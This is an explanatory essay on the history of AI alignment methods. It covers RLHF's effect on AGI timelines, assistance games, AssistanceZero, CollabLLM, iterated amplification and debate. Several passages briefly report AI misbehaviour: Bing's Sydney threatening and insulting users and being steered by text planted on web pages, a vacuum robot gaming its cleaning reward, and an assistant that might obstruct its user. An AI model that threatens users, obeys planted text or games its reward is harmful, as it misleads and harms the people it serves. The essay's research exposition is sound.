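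They then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending, and so gave it three to five times the weight, which turns one or two weeks into three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

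Both estimates are about the release of ChatGPT, and they differ mostly because of views about investors and competition. RLHF's share of each estimate depends on how much of ChatGPT's impact required it. Habryka thought at least half did, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that supervised training would have done about as well, and he attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat interface and to how little the public knew about recent progress. On that view, RLHF accounts for very little of the one to four weeks, so the two disagree more about RLHF than their overall estimates suggest.

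Christiano later added a footnote to the post with a third estimate, covering Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. Christiano guessed that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But they aren't comparable with Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, because they measure one person's contribution and include work on language models themselves. Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

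### Two natural experiments

OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5 that looked like a direct test of two training methods. It used supervised training for text-davinci-002 and reinforcement learning against a reward model for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A commenter who used the models most days found that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT much better at conversation from the first day.

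The test is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, including the data. More importantly, text-davinci-002 was also trained using human feedback. People rated the outputs of earlier models, and OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the best ones, which is close to how Carey trained quantilizers. One commenter argued that this already counts as a kind of reinforcement learning, and others objected. Both versions used human judgments, though in different ways, so comparing them can't show what a company could have sold without any.

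Habryka's preferred evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney threatened and insulted users. Habryka relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts, the next best thing to RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, RLHF might have made Sydney a viable product rather than an embarrassment.

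Sydney's failures had several other possible causes. Sydney often repeated itself, more than text-davinci-002 or LaMDA did, so Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Sydney also read web pages, and users planted text online to steer it, which they could not do with ChatGPT at the time. Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone. That would have been a better test than Sydney's first weeks, because Microsoft would have had time to correct simple mistakes.

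Sydney did expose a problem with the first comparison. Benchmarks and casual use show how good a model's typical answers are, but a large company may care more about the model's worst answers, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw a small difference and Habryka saw a decisive one, and it seems the most plausible reading of the evidence they had.

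Ziegler's experiments are better controlled than either example, because the supervised model and the model trained with human feedback started from the same network. Raters preferred the human-feedback model's summaries of Reddit posts by 97% to 3%. But the supervised model had learned to imitate reference summaries that the raters also disliked, and the raters seem to have rewarded copying. In Kreutzer's work, supervised training on 153,000 reference translations could add up to 7 BLEU points, against 1.1 for human ratings. That comparison favors supervised training because it had far more data and because BLEU measures similarity to references, which supervised training teaches directly. Ziegler's test similarly favored human feedback, since it measured the kind of preferences that model was trained on.

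The later popularity of direct preference optimization, which skips reinforcement learning, suggests that much of the value of RLHF comes from the human comparisons. But reinforcement learning has also proved useful without human ratings, in the reasoning models described earlier. Neither development settles whether a good supervised chatbot would have caught on in 2022.

### How much sooner

Without OpenAI's language team, the field would have had the basic method almost as soon. Kreutzer's team trained a translation system on a reward learned from people more than a year before Ziegler's paper from OpenAI, and Böhm's team did the same for summaries in the same year as Ziegler's. The 2017 paper may have encouraged both groups, but the translation researchers had been working toward the method since 2015. Böhm's team also wrote that the idea could help with translation and dialogue, so they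 knew it applied beyond summaries.

The head start was longer for large, general-purpose models. OpenAI published its method in 2019, along with code for a smaller model, so other companies could then copy it without inventing anything. Three years later, most of the laboratories that had copied it for chatbots had people from the original projects. Other companies evidently didn't expect the method to be worth the effort. They would probably have changed their minds once chatbots became products and customers started complaining about bad answers, because comparing two answers is an easy way to turn such complaints into training data.

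A reasonable guess is that the people at OpenAI brought RLHF to a widely used chatbot one or two years sooner than it would otherwise have arrived. The difference could be smaller if Schulman's team would have built it anyway, or larger if companies would have been content with supervised training. Christiano concedes that the early start was worth less than planned. Its purpose was to move on to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano had expected these methods to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size.

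## Assistance games and hidden-goal decision problems

In RLHF, people only judge what a system does. An assistance game instead models a person and a machine working on the same task. They share a reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the version best known in alignment research in 2016. A group at Oregon State University had published a similar model in 2007, for reasons other than AI safety. Two members of that group, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, also co-wrote the 2012 paper that Christiano's team followed in 2017 when it had people compare short clips.

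### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues at Oregon State wanted software that could organize tasks for office workers or help people with dementia. Such an assistant can see what a person does but not the person's goal. Their 2007 paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that takes a series of actions without seeing everything that matters, and so has to act on probabilities. In their version, the person's goal is the only thing the assistant can't see.

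By 2010 the group was calling this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper, give the full definition. The person starts with a goal g, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach, and the assistant knows only how likely each goal is. The two then take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. The person follows a fixed policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s for each goal and "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant watches the person's actions and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

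$$P(g \mid \text{history}, a) \;\propto\; P(g \mid \text{history})\;\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

Suppose a user saving a file is equally likely to want the tax folder or the photo folder. People who want the tax folder open "Documents" first 90% of the time, and people who want the photo folder do so 20% of the time. Once the user opens "Documents", the probability that they want the tax folder rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and an assistant might offer a shortcut to it.

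Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, even when no action has a random effect. Computer scientists therefore believe that no fast algorithm can solve the problem in general. Removing random effects makes an ordinary POMDP easier, but it doesn't make a hidden-goal problem easier, because the person's own behavior can supply the randomness.

They therefore studied a restricted version in which the assistant offers to help with one next step. If the person wants that step, the pair earns a bonus of 1, and if not, the person ignores the offer without penalty. Offering the step the person is most likely to want does nearly as well as possible. The expected number of missed bonuses, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which is 10 for 1,024 equally likely folders. In the simplest case, where each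 goal determines every step, a wrong offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so ten wrong offers are enough to identify one folder among 1,024.

In two game-like environments, the assistants substantially reduced human subjects' work. In a third test, on finding folders, the general method compared favorably with a program other researchers had written for that task. Fern and colleagues concede that simpler, specialized programs could handle all three tasks, but they wanted a single method that would save developers from designing each assistant by hand.

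### A person who can teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong objective. One of their examples is a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and so keeps dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. They saw two flaws in addressing this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. The first is that a robot that watches people fetch coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximize the person's reward instead. The second is that the method assumes people act efficiently, and good teachers often don't.

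In their game, a person H knows the reward parameters θ and a robot R does not. Both receive the same reward, and the solution is the pair of policies that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

where γ discounts later rewards. The sum itself could appear in Fern's papers. The new part is that the maximization covers the person's policy as well as the robot's.

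A toy example in the paper shows why this matters. A person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, but the robot concludes that the person likes staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot can take this as a sign that the two kinds are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ below one half, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so making one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446.

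In NIPS's published reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of the four reviewers asked whether this happens only because the person and the robot can do different things. In this example it does. If the robot could also make only two items, the person with θ = 0.49 would do better to make two staples and let the robot copy. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an experiment in which both sides had the same moves on a grid, and teaching still helped. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more from the teaching demonstrations on every measure. A program played the person, and reviewers complained about the lack of real data.

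### The two models side by side

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2014 article and call its model a special case of theirs, in which θ stands for a particular goal. They say the key difference is that Fern's group modeled the person as part of the environment, while their own model treats the person as an actor, which is necessary to represent an incentive to teach. This is a fair description. None of the four reviewers mentioned Fern's work, and one called the discussion of related research very comprehensive.

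| | Hidden-goal problem | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine doesn't know | Which of a finite set of goals the person has | The parameters of the person's reward function |
| Whose reward counts | The person's | The person's |
| Order of play | The two take turns | Both act at each step, with turn-taking as a special case |
| The person's behavior | Given in advance, and possibly poor | Part of the solution |
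| What a solution is | A policy for the machine | A policy for each of them |
| Teaching | Only if the designer puts it into π | Follows from the shared reward |
| Motive | Useful assistants | Value alignment, and usable robots |

Suppose a machine has to bring someone tea or coffee and considers both equally likely to be the right choice. The right drink scores +1, the wrong one scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.1. Guessing has an expected score of 0. If the person answers honestly, asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so a machine built on either model asks. It would skip the question only if it were more than 95% sure of the answer. In the hidden-goal model, the designer has to specify that the person answers honestly, while in the cooperative game the person does so because both players want the right drink delivered.

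Now suppose the machine can't ask, but the person can first point at the right drink, which reduces the reward by 0.1. People making their own drinks have no reason to point, so if the designer built π from records of them, the hidden-goal model predicts no pointing, and the machine guesses, with an expected value of 0. The cooperative game predicts that the person will point, because doing so raises the pair's reward to 0.9. The hidden-goal machine would also respond correctly if the designer thought to add pointing to π.

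The best pair of policies does better than 0.9. If the person and the robot agree that silence means tea, the person points only when they want coffee, and the average is 0.95. They could equally agree that silence means coffee. If each assumes a different agreement, the person who wants tea stays silent and gets coffee, and the average falls to −0.05, which is worse than guessing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair assumes the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which they call infeasible in reality. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study how the two sides could instead learn to coordinate over many rounds. Their algorithms come close to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and the researchers prove that no efficient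 algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

The 2016 model also assumes that people know their own reward function. As an intern with Hadfield-Menell in 2017, Lawrence Chan worked on a version in which the person has to try things, such as an unfamiliar food, to find out whether they are good. Chan writes in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that the main result was that a robot may stop the person from ever learning what they like if it ignores their need to try things.

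### Fixing the person's policy

Rohin Shah and colleagues connected the two models in 2020. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*, they showed that once the person's policy is fixed, finding the machine's best policy in an assistance game is the same as solving a POMDP for one agent. The machine can treat the person as part of how the world changes:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

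Here T gives the probability of each next state when both players' actions are known, and T′ gives it when only the robot's action is known. The parameters θ become a hidden part of the state, and the person's actions provide evidence about θ. This is Fern's model except for the order of play and the wider choice of rewards.

The 2016 paper also reduced its game to a POMDP, but the POMDP's single agent is an imaginary coordinator who gives the person a complete rule, with one action for each possible θ. If the person has five actions and there are ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has to choose among 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this exponential growth and still found the optimal solution. Their method also works if the person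 isn't perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person taught the robot and the robot understood the teaching.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make assistance games work at a much larger scale. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, whoever places it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

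PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, failed because placing a block early in training usually lost a point, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the team warns that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a search algorithm uses those predictions to compare possible moves. The search comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go.

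The team also needed a realistic model of the person. They first tried models that simply maximize reward, but these completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The model they chose combines search with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. In half of those sessions an experienced player was helping. With this simulated person, the assistants performed as follows:

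| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two wrong ones.

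Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they didn't compare the two. They found RLHF hard to apply because raters would have to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. So their experiment shows that assistance games beat imitation in this setting, which is less than the paper's framing suggests.

They also fixed the model of the person before training the assistant, so they solved a hidden-goal problem. Any teaching in it came from the recordings, not from the incentive that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had added. The safety arguments and many of the people came from Berkeley, and Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan co-authored both papers, but the mathematical problem was closer to the one from Oregon State.

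The group shares the credit. Laidlaw and colleagues write that Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's introduced assistance games under other names, though they date Fern's contribution to 2014 instead of 2007. The overlap does not seem to have caused a public quarrel like the one over generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators. Laidlaw and colleagues also list papers from 2013 and 2015 as small-scale assistance games. Those papers predate the 2016 model, so the label is retrospective, though reasonable.

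### Is RLHF an assistance game?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes its work as something that could be seen as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person can only state preferences. This is true if θ stands for the reward function, the person's only action is choosing between two clips, and the person's policy is fixed as the Bradley-Terry formula. The 2016 paper also describes a two-phase game, where the robot first learns from the person and then acts alone to maximize the average reward under its resulting beliefs. RLHF approximates this with a fitted reward model.

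These restrictions leave out most of what makes the game interesting, because the person has no chance to teach and the machine never weighs asking against acting. In the tea and coffee example, suppose raters know which drink the user wants and score one reply at a time. A guess is equally likely to score +1 or −1, for an average of 0. A question scores −0.1, because asking carries a small penalty and hasn't yet produced a drink. Training on these scores teaches the machine to guess, although asking is the better choice in both formal models. If raters liked questions, RLHF would produce them, but it would be rewarding the raters' taste rather than the value of the answer.

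The framework is also so general that it is easy to call something an instance of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that even ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which is much older than the framework, fits into it.

Evidence of influence would be a feature of the 2017 algorithm that came from the game, or a statement from the team that the game led them to it. The paper instead points to the work of Akrour's and Wilson's groups. The team also says that it should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, which is how the machine decides whether to ask in an assistance game, but it cites Akrour's group and another paper for that idea, not Hadfield-Menell. The team knew the 2016 paper and may have found it encouraging, but on this evidence the "instance of" remark is relabeling, even though the team itself made the remark when it first published the algorithm.

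The case that the 2016 game influenced the research agenda that followed is slightly stronger. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues describe the game as a formal model of reward modeling and say that two of its insights also motivate their own plan. But they object that the game leaves out important details. In an efficient solution, the person might simply transmit θ to the machine, after which both could run ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas in practice, finding an efficient way to communicate what the person wants is a large part of the problem.

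Chan, who worked on these models, doesn't credit them with RLHF. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that assistance games never gained much traction, and that the standard method of 2022 was much cruder, since no person acted alongside the AI and uncertainty about preferences wasn't modeled explicitly. Chan thinks assistance games didn't catch on because the formalisms were too hard to apply to large models. AssistanceZero weakens that explanation a little, but it came after RLHF had become standard.

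### Chatbots that ask questions

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for training language models as assistants. Developers would collect task descriptions, have one model play a user with a task in mind, train the assistant over whole conversations, and have another model judge whether the assistant completed the task. This would reward the assistant for asking clarifying questions when they help.

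Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Microsoft built something very similar in the same year. In *CollabLLM*, they give a simulated user a hidden goal and score each reply by what happens later in the conversation. The score combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. They estimate this score by simulating a few turns ahead for each possible reply.

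With this training, a small Llama model did 18.5% better on average at editing documents, coding and mathematics than the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In a study, it raised 201 people's satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, it asked about 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked too readily, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

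The simulated user corresponds to Fern's π, and the hidden goal to Fern's g, but Wu and colleagues do not cite Fern, Hadfield-Menell or Laidlaw. They present their work as a correction to RLHF's usual practice of rewarding single replies, and they relate it to earlier research on clarifying questions and multi-turn training. Other recent work also reaches this structure through research on dialogue. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to account for the cost of a question. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews methods for teaching language models to ask questions, but does not mention assistance games. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a benchmark where the assistant has to discover a simulated user's hidden intent without asking unnecessary questions.

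Assistance games directly inspired Chan's own paper, but the published version doesn't mention the 2016 paper, an omission Chan now considers an overreaction to reviewers. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove that an idea was rediscovered independently. Still, Wu and colleagues had an obvious way to reach the idea on their own. Anyone who sees a chatbot guess when it should ask, and who can easily simulate users, might decide to reward whole conversations. CollabLLM therefore looks like an independent rediscovery of the hidden-goal problem. It isn't a rediscovery of what the 2016 paper added, because its simulated user does not learn to teach.

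Some researchers do start from the assistance-game formalism. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define conversation as an assistance game and have a language model estimate whether a question would help enough to justify asking it. In a household task-planning test, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences without training. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

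Their method also takes into account that users can correct mistakes, which they say earlier work on clarification neglected. Suppose the person in the drinks example can exchange the wrong drink for the right one, with a total penalty of 0.1. A right guess is then worth 1 and a wrong guess 0.9. Each is equally likely, so guessing is worth 0.95 on average and the machine shouldn't ask. In their experiments on ambiguous questions, the method also often chose not to ask when the penalty for corrections was small. A chatbot trained simply to ask more would ask unnecessarily in such cases, so the formalism has practical value here.

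Like Laidlaw's team, they fix the user's policy to make the problem solvable. They cite Hadfield-Menell and Laidlaw for this step, although it turns the game back into the kind of problem that Fern's group described in 2007.

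## Iterated amplification and debate beside their machine learning counterparts

In an assistance game the person knows what counts as a good result, and in RLHF people can recognize one. Neither is true of a question like which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and building one and watching it for ten years would be too slow for training. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, published two methods for such questions, iterated amplification and debate, which both build on RLHF. When Christiano and Amodei announced amplification on OpenAI's website, they described it as an extension of their work on human feedback and said they had explored all these methods only in a preliminary way.

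Iterated amplification resembles the way DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Debate shares its name with a later technique in which language models correct one another's answers.

### A person with copies of a model

Christiano described the idea in October 2016 in a post called *Capability amplification*. Suppose a question-answering system cannot determine whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask it separately how much of each dissolves in a liter (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar) and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the system together have answered a question that was too hard for the system alone.

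Two years later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person H receives a question, asks a model X a series of simpler questions, and uses the replies to write an answer. X then learns to produce that answer without the intermediate questions. As X improves, H can use it to answer harder questions, and X learns from those answers too. At the start, X replies at random, so H in effect works alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's part and generates the training data for X.

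The team tested the method on five puzzles, with a short program in place of H. One puzzle gives a reordering σ of 64 items and asks where an item ends up after k rounds of it. The program can look up the effect of a single round, and it splits longer questions in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

To find where an item is after 12 rounds, the program asks X where the item is after 6, then where an item in that position would be after 6 more. An odd number of rounds takes one extra lookup. X first learns to answer for 2 or 3 rounds, which the program can work out by lookup alone. The program then uses X's answers for 2 or 3 rounds to teach it 4 to 7, and three more doublings extend X's range to 63 rounds.

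X learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle. But as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show whether people can break real problems into pieces, and the whole method depends on that. The 2016 post gives a hard case in which people who have never studied calculus, and who can each work for only one day, try to write a good textbook on general relativity together. It might be that none of them would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread among them.

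### The same loop in Hex and Go

About seven months after the post, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced a method they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network quickly suggests moves. A slower tree search starts from those suggestions, simulates thousands of continuations, and usually finds better moves. The network then learns to imitate the search, which improves its suggestions and strengthens the next search.

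A search guided by such a network beat the same search without it in 97% of games, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56%. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used the same number of search steps.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same loop. According to Anthony and colleagues, DeepMind developed the algorithm independently and used about 100,000 times as much computation as they had. DeepMind submitted its paper before Anthony and colleagues' paper appeared in May but published it afterwards, so this is a clear case of simultaneous discovery.

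Side by side, the two loops are:

$$\text{Expert iteration:}\quad X \leftarrow \text{imitate}\big(\text{Search}(X)\big)$$

$$\text{Amplification:}\quad X \leftarrow \text{imitate}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X)\big)$$

Iterated amplification and AlphaGo Zero both use a slow process that calls on a fast model many times to get a better result than the model could alone, and both train the model to reach that result in one step. On October 19, 2017, the day the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which calls the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

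### What the missing reward changes

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) describes expert iteration as closely related to amplification, with the key difference that amplification has no external objective. In Hex or Go, expert iteration searches for winning moves, and the rules of the game determine who has won. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the human expert splits up questions and combines the replies.

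Christiano's team deliberately designed iterated amplification without an external reward function. A search needs a score to optimize, and a strong enough search for a transit design that riders rate highly might raise the ratings without improving anyone's journey. In his 2017 post, Christiano argues that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting an already well-behaved system think for longer might.

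The drawback is that errors can build up. Suppose that in the reordering puzzle X never exceeds 95% accuracy on the shortest questions, that each longer question needs two correct replies from the level below, and that errors are independent. Accuracy then falls with each level, to 90%, 81%, 66% and finally 44% on the longest questions. In the actual experiment, X became accurate enough on short questions that each level lost only a little. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine a winner even when both players are terrible, so the program always gets some correct information from outside itself.

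Commenters on the 2017 post raised this problem. One reply, apparently by Christiano, agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and says this partly motivated the 2018 experiments. So AlphaGo Zero seems to have influenced research on amplification by giving researchers a concern to test, but it wasn't the source of the idea.

### Who had the loop first

Christiano's 2016 post on amplification came before expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero. But "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) cites those two and not the post, so someone who read only the paper would probably conclude that amplification was adapted from expert iteration.

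The post's account of the loop is incomplete, though. It explains the amplifying step in detail, but Christiano calls the plan for combining it with training "very informal" and says the topic is unlikely to suit machine learning researchers. Anthony's team, by contrast, published an algorithm and showed that it worked.

Nothing suggests that the post influenced their work. Anthony and colleagues cite no alignment research, and they present their method as an extension of imitation learning, inspired by psychologists' distinction between fast intuition and slow reasoning. The loop also has older, well-known precedents. Anthony's team points out that with a simpler search their method becomes a version of policy iteration, a standard technique that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Christiano and colleagues compare both methods to dynamic programming, which solves a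 problem by building on stored answers to smaller ones. Given these precedents, it isn't surprising that three groups arrived at similar loops within about a year.

Amplification and expert iteration therefore use the same loop for different purposes. Calling AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for an alignment strategy relabeled it after the fact, though this happened unusually fast and was done by the person best placed to do it. The label fits the training procedure well but leaves out the one contribution Christiano's team claimed, which was running the loop without an external reward.

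Much of machine learning still uses an outside reward. The reasoning models described earlier learn from programs that check their answers, so they are more like AlphaGo Zero than amplification. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) discusses AlphaGo using the same psychology that inspired Anthony's team, relating fast thinking to learning and slow thinking to planning. People on alignment forums have compared amplification to training a language model on the conclusions of its own longer reasoning. The comparison is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the technique came from Christiano's work.

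### Two opposed players and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The systems learn by playing against themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. *AI safety via debate* describes AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as a debater with the rules of Go as the judge. After training, a system can answer the question without holding a debate.

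"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, and the judge has had to follow only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. The method depends on the paper's explicit claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

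Their mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts her side:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. The judge has no time to count them, but can ask Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, check that they add up to her total, and let Bob say which one is wrong. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. The judge repeats this on the half Bob picks, and after 40 halvings the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. This works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. If Alice hid her error in one number and Bob picked halves at random,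 he would find it about once in a trillion debates.

Debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single system's answer can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE. The team's proof takes two sentences, because a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE by formulas like the one above. Their new step was to treat the judge as a human supervisor and the players as AI systems. Amplification can also settle any problem in PSPACE, because these are the same problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly splitting them to a moderate depth.

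The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits and a neural network judge that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player had to beat all nine possible lies, and did so for 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%, because the honest player could no longer choose pixels to rule out one particular lie. A search program played both sides, so the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

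### Agreement instead of victory

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "debate" for a different procedure. Several copies of a language model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. After a few rounds they almost always agree. The procedure involves no training, so anyone with access to a chatbot can use it.

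One test question was how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute if it stops 40% of the way through for a 20-minute update and then starts again from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160.

The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds:

| Task | Single answer | Model reviews its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
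|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Quality of chess moves (points) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| Exam questions | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | – | 45.2% |

Debate came first on every task, but the evidence that it beats voting is weaker than the evidence that it beats a single answer. On school mathematics, debate led voting by four points on 100 problems, which could be due to chance, and it generated at least twice as many responses per question. Its 13-point lead in arithmetic is stronger evidence. Du and colleagues left voting out of the last three tasks because free-form responses are hard to compare, although the exam questions were multiple-choice.

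The copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. They were also very hard to persuade when they had all started with the same answer, so an error they all shared would probably survive the debate. The team found the models "agreeable", perhaps because of RLHF, and got better results from prompts that made them more stubborn.

Irving's debate and Du's procedure share little beyond the name and the general idea of models criticizing one another. Under Irving's 2018 rules, a player can win by disputing a false answer the players had agreed on. Du's procedure has no opponents, no judge and no reward for exposing a mistake. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't apply to it, and it doesn't rely on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving's team wanted a weak judge to be able to supervise much stronger systems, while Du's team wanted more accurate answers.

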